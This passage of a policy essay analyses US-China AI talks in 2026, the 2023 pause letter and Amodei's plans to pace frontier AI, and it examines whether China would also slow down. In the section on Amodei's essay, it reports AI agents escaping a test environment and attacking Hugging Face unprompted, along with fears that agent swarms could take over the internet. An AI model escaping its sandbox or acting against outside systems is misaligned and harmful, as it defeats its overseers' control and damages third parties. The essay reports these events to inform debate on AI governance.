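| Agenda | Bessent expected talks on testing models before release and on human judgment | Public summary lists no specific areas of work |
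| Human role in military decisions | Bessent announced an agreement in November | Published account of the November meeting does not mention one |

The American wording could mislead readers of Tegmark, because it uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A dialogue under that name therefore does not commit either government to discuss machines far more capable than people. The Chinese wording does not suggest that Beijing refused to discuss them.

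On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had given up its broad, multilateral approach to AI for the narrower American focus on safety and alerts. Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the US but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). In November, after the US signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, the ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings (in translation). Zeng (2026) quotes the full reply in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

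### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers the speech, reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the talks, who would staff the incident channel or what would count as a reportable incident. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

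Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi again asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders' terms also differ in the Chinese-language account, Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, where Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence", while Trump lists "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation.

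The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By the end of the month, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Published accounts of the summit also do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue. Any November exchange seems to have produced just this pledge, which only the American side has described in detail.

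In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. China has since agreed to an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, a wider rule for military decisions. Both could help prevent an accidental war, but they don't limit how capable a system a Chinese laboratory may build, so a race to AGI could continue.

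Cooperation on safety has not eased the contest over technology either. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

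### Fear of AI, fear for the Party, or diplomacy

Chinese leaders may talk about human control of AI because they fear AI that nobody can control, because they fear losing the Party's hold on society, or because China is behind and benefits from slowing the front-runner. One person could easily have all three motives, but each would lead to different behaviour.

Past talks support the diplomatic explanation. At the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent a team of technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a "mismatch". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing seemed to see those talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as climate talks had once done. Holding the 2026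 dialogue inside the trade negotiations fits this pattern. If diplomacy is the main motive, China will probably keep linking safety to the removal of chip controls, and its interest in limits will probably fade as its models catch up.

Chinese state media attacked the proposal that American executives made in September. A country that simply wanted its rival to slow down should have welcomed it, or at least kept quiet. The most likely reason for the attack is that Amodei's plan would have kept the chip controls and asked China to accept limits too, which would have held Chinese laboratories in second place. The attack is therefore good evidence that Beijing disliked the terms, but little evidence of whether it fears the technology.

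Fear for the Party's own authority best explains China's binding rules. Such a fear would lead the Party to strictly control anything that communicates with the public and to take much less interest in what a model does inside a laboratory. Tegmark's argument also starts from leaders' desire to keep their power, but that desire alone is not enough to establish his conclusion. A government that worried only about private companies or disloyal chatbots could put its best laboratory under state control and keep racing. A government has a reason to stop only if it believes that the state could also lose control of the system.

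If China's leaders really feared losing control of AI, they would act on that fear even when it hurt their other interests. They might block the open release of a Chinese model because it could copy itself, or forbid laboratories to automate AI research without a licence. They might report a serious accident at a Chinese company through the new channel before anyone abroad found out, or let outsiders check how China's data centres train models. The other two motives would not explain these steps well. A censor has little reason to regulate research that the public never sees, and a government trying to slow a rival has no reason to expose its own weaknesses. It would also be strong evidence of fear if China caught up with the US and kept asking for limits.

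None of these decisions is on the public record so far. That doesn't prove indifference, since an American government that had accepted strict limits would also have more right to demand them of China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by ABC News, says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, expects progress on narrower matters. She argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

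The economics writer Noah Smith, unlike Tegmark, assumes that China is not yet scared enough. On 14 September, the day of Guo's "fear-mongering" answer, he argued that sceptics in the AI safety debate and China both needed to become "properly scared" (Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Tegmark and Smith can both be partly right. Chinese officials and scholars describe loss of control in terms that Tegmark would accept, yet the government has not acted as though it expects the danger soon. On that view, the claim that China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI predicts how they would act once convinced of the danger, but is a poor guide to their actions in the near term.

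This weakens the reply to the race argument but does not overturn it. In the payoff example, the case for holding back depended on confidence in the rival, and speeches justify only a little confidence. But the claim that China will never stop is no better supported, because nobody has yet offered Beijing a halt that binds both countries equally and leaves out the chip dispute.

If Smith is right that China needs persuading, American companies are badly placed to do it. They pair their warnings with requests for tighter chip controls, and the Global Times easily presented those warnings as a sales strategy. Chinese scientists' own tests would be harder to dismiss, as would details of real accidents shared between governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could agree to make laboratories report any loss of control over their own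 models, even if nobody outside has noticed. That would be a much smaller commitment than a pause, and Beijing's response would show whether "human control" covers Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

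## Was the pause letter unilateral disarmament?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked every AI lab in the world to pause, although nobody has offered Beijing an equal halt. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on them to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

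During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols would have to ensure that any system that met them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work could continue. Companies could still sell their existing models, and FLI encouraged research to make those models more accurate, more secure and easier to interpret.

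The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), nine days after the letter's date. FLI staff had written the letter after consulting Russell, Bengio and others. They said it concerned "a very small pool of actors", and suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. They believed that the companies themselves wanted a pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure.

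### The charge and the reply

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". At a hearing that month, Senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk was to pause while America's competitors leapt ahead. In May, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the same point about adversaries overseas: "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop".

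All three imagined an American halt that China ignored, but FLI had not proposed that. FLI replied that the pause applied only to the largest AI projects, and that none of these would "win" by building something powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. It added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Tegmark had mocked the same worry in TIME. Russell told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China. He said developers there were mostly building "copycat systems" not nearly as good as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

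The point about six months doesn't fit well with the rest of FLI's answer. If every key actor paused, nobody could catch up, however long the pause lasted, so the length matters only if somebody refuses to join. FLI was therefore also defending a pause that China might not observe, on the grounds that America would still be ahead after six months.

### What the pause would have meant in practice

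FLI's letter named no country and set the same terms for everyone, but it would have held back American companies far more than Chinese ones. In March 2023, nearly all the companies able to train something more powerful than GPT-4 were American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, American-owned. A Chinese laboratory could have obeyed the letter in full and still spent the six months catching up with GPT-4.

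The letter also gave no method for verifying the pause. FLI did ask for "oversight and tracking" of advanced systems and large pools of computing power, but listed this with new regulators and an auditing industry as something developers and policymakers should build. It admitted that this work would take longer than six months. The pause was supposed to be verifiable from the start, but much of what was needed to verify it did not exist.

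The call for a moratorium has the same weakness. FLI did not say which governments should act, or whether one should wait for another. If the United States had imposed a moratorium and China had not, the result would have been the unilateral restraint that Schmidt and Sherman feared.

If American laboratories lead by *L* months and pause for *T* months while Chinese laboratories continue at a fraction *r* of their normal speed, the remaining lead is *L* − *rT* months. In October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, the Chinese company Baidu claimed that its Ernie model had matched it. If that claim was true and Chinese laboratories had kept working at full speed, a six-month pause would have reduced a seven-month lead to one month. On these assumptions, FLI was right that the Chinese laboratories would not have caught up, but they could have come close. FLI had also asked for *at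 least* six months, and a seven-month pause would have eliminated the lead.

FLI proposed a pause that would bind everyone, so it was not asking for unilateral disarmament. But one likely result was that only American companies would pause, which would have been disarmament by the West alone. FLI had no way to prevent this and could only hope that all the key actors would join.

### A narrower gap

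American laboratories can rely less on their lead now. If it is four months, the same six-month halt leaves China two months ahead.

Yet the gap in computing power is enormous. The Decoder's report on Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are close partly because of smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, and partly because of distillation.

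These explanations lead to different estimates of *r*. Distillation only helps a laboratory copy what American models can already do, so an American halt would eventually slow the copiers too, whereas smuggled chips would keep working during a halt. With a four-month lead and a six-month halt, the United States stays ahead if Chinese progress falls below two thirds of its normal speed. *America First*, a 2026 essay, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Nobody has tested this, and an American government would be taking a large risk if it relied on the assumption that copying explains most of China's progress.

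The narrow gap therefore undermines FLI's reassurance that a short pause would give up little, but if anything it strengthens FLI's argument for a pause that includes everyone, since neither country can now slow down for long without some assurance about the other.

### No pause, and an accusation from the other side

According to Fortune (2023), the first 1,100 signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran the laboratories it most concerned, did not sign.

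No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", but he described this as the company's own plan and made no commitment that a rival could rely on. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom" against one another. This fits FLI's prediction about competitive pressure. It also shows the limits of an open letter, which can show each company that others want a pause too but cannot make any of them pause first.

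FLI later changed what it asked for. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition with no fixed end date, to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Amodei later asked what anyone would do with a six-month pause, a question that does not apply to an open-ended ban. The statement does not solve the problem of verification, and a ban of unknown length requires even more trust between rivals.

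The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, has made nearly the opposite charge to Schmidt's. He argues that warnings of imminent AGI helped speed up the race. People who give such warnings say that AGI is close, immensely powerful and beyond anyone's control, but a government that believes only the part about power has a new reason to hurry.

Washington's behaviour partly supports this, since the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project followed officials' growing belief that AGI was near. But companies were also promoting AGI for their own reasons, and OpenAI and Google were already racing before FLI published anything about a pause. FLI had anticipated the complaint about hype, and answered that it assumed AGI was possible and might come sooner than many expected. If FLI was right, keeping quiet would have left only the promoters to describe the technology.

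### September 2026

The question of a slowdown returned when Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on the early training of AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more cautious of the two. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

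The China argument was intensifying that same week. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) quoted Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that Saturday, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

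He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

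Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause meant for laboratory research, but FLI also wanted time to set up regulators, auditors and ways to track computing power. That work did not require a dangerous model to study, and Amodei's plan would have been easier to carry out if it had been done by 2026.

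### The China clause

Amodei attached a condition that FLI had not. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, Amodei argued, those projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if the projects escaped disaster, they could be used to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

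Amodei's condition is hard to reconcile with the time he hoped to gain. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies are only a few months ahead, they cannot take a year under his rule unless export controls first widen the lead or China slows down too. The global step, which he expected to be difficult, therefore matters more to the plan than its place at the end suggests.

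Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots or factories. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that a Chinese government would keep control of it. And he warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

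### The industry agrees and the president does not

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace on the day the essay appeared. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to back a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

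The company heads' quick agreement gives some support to Russell's February remark that they wanted to disarm but could not do so alone. However, agreeing in a social media post commits them to little, and only Amodei had made a specific commitment in his own essay. Altman promised similar outside oversight and said details would follow.

Trump answered on Sunday in Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reports that he complained of "very negative forces" raising fears of things that "won't happen". He said "we could put guardrails" on AI, but by his summit with Xi he was reluctant to add new ones because he feared the US would lose its lead. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

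The "gift to China" charge applies even less well to Amodei's plan than to the pause letter, because he had made the American lead an explicit limit on slowing down.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Amodei's plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All AI labs at once | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then rival governments |
| What changes | No training above GPT-4 | Capabilities improve more slowly, but training continues |
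| How long | At least six months | No fixed period |
| Verification | Required, but no method given | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| China | Not named, but "all key actors" would include any Chinese lab at the frontier | Chip controls, with coordination "to the extent this is possible" |
| Role of government | Moratorium if companies fail to pause | Require evaluators, support limits on pace, negotiate abroad |

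Amodei's plan would stop less than the letter would have, but its provisions for checking compliance are much better. It also leaves the companies with more influence over the pace. Karpf (2026) objected to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed its chief executive proposed to regulate. FLI had written in 2023 that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

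FLI responded coolly to the new mood. On 24 September, after world leaders at the United Nations had called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said practical solutions were needed (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Amodei still belongs to Tegmark's Camp A because he wants to reach superintelligence more slowly, whereas FLI wants to prohibit it.

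### What had slowed by December

Oversight changed before the pace of development did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A White House accord had also recommended similar steps across the industry. He proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a pace for the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

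Anthropic still released a new frontier model that same month, Claude Mythos 5.2, whose unwritten reasoning worried the company's own researchers. The release did not break Amodei's promise, because he had said from the beginning that pacing would not halt training. But he had given no baseline, so nobody outside the company could say how much sooner the model would have come out without the new policy.

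In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed much of the proposed law and agreed that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz was less persuaded by the strategy behind the law. Anthropic hopes that leading the field will get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, but its lead also draws them towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz believes those practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade.

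In the November essay Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December he was willing to support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. FLI had asked in March 2023 for a verifiable pause by all key actors. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help show Beijing what one American company is doing, but a freeze on Amodei's terms would need comparable access to laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.
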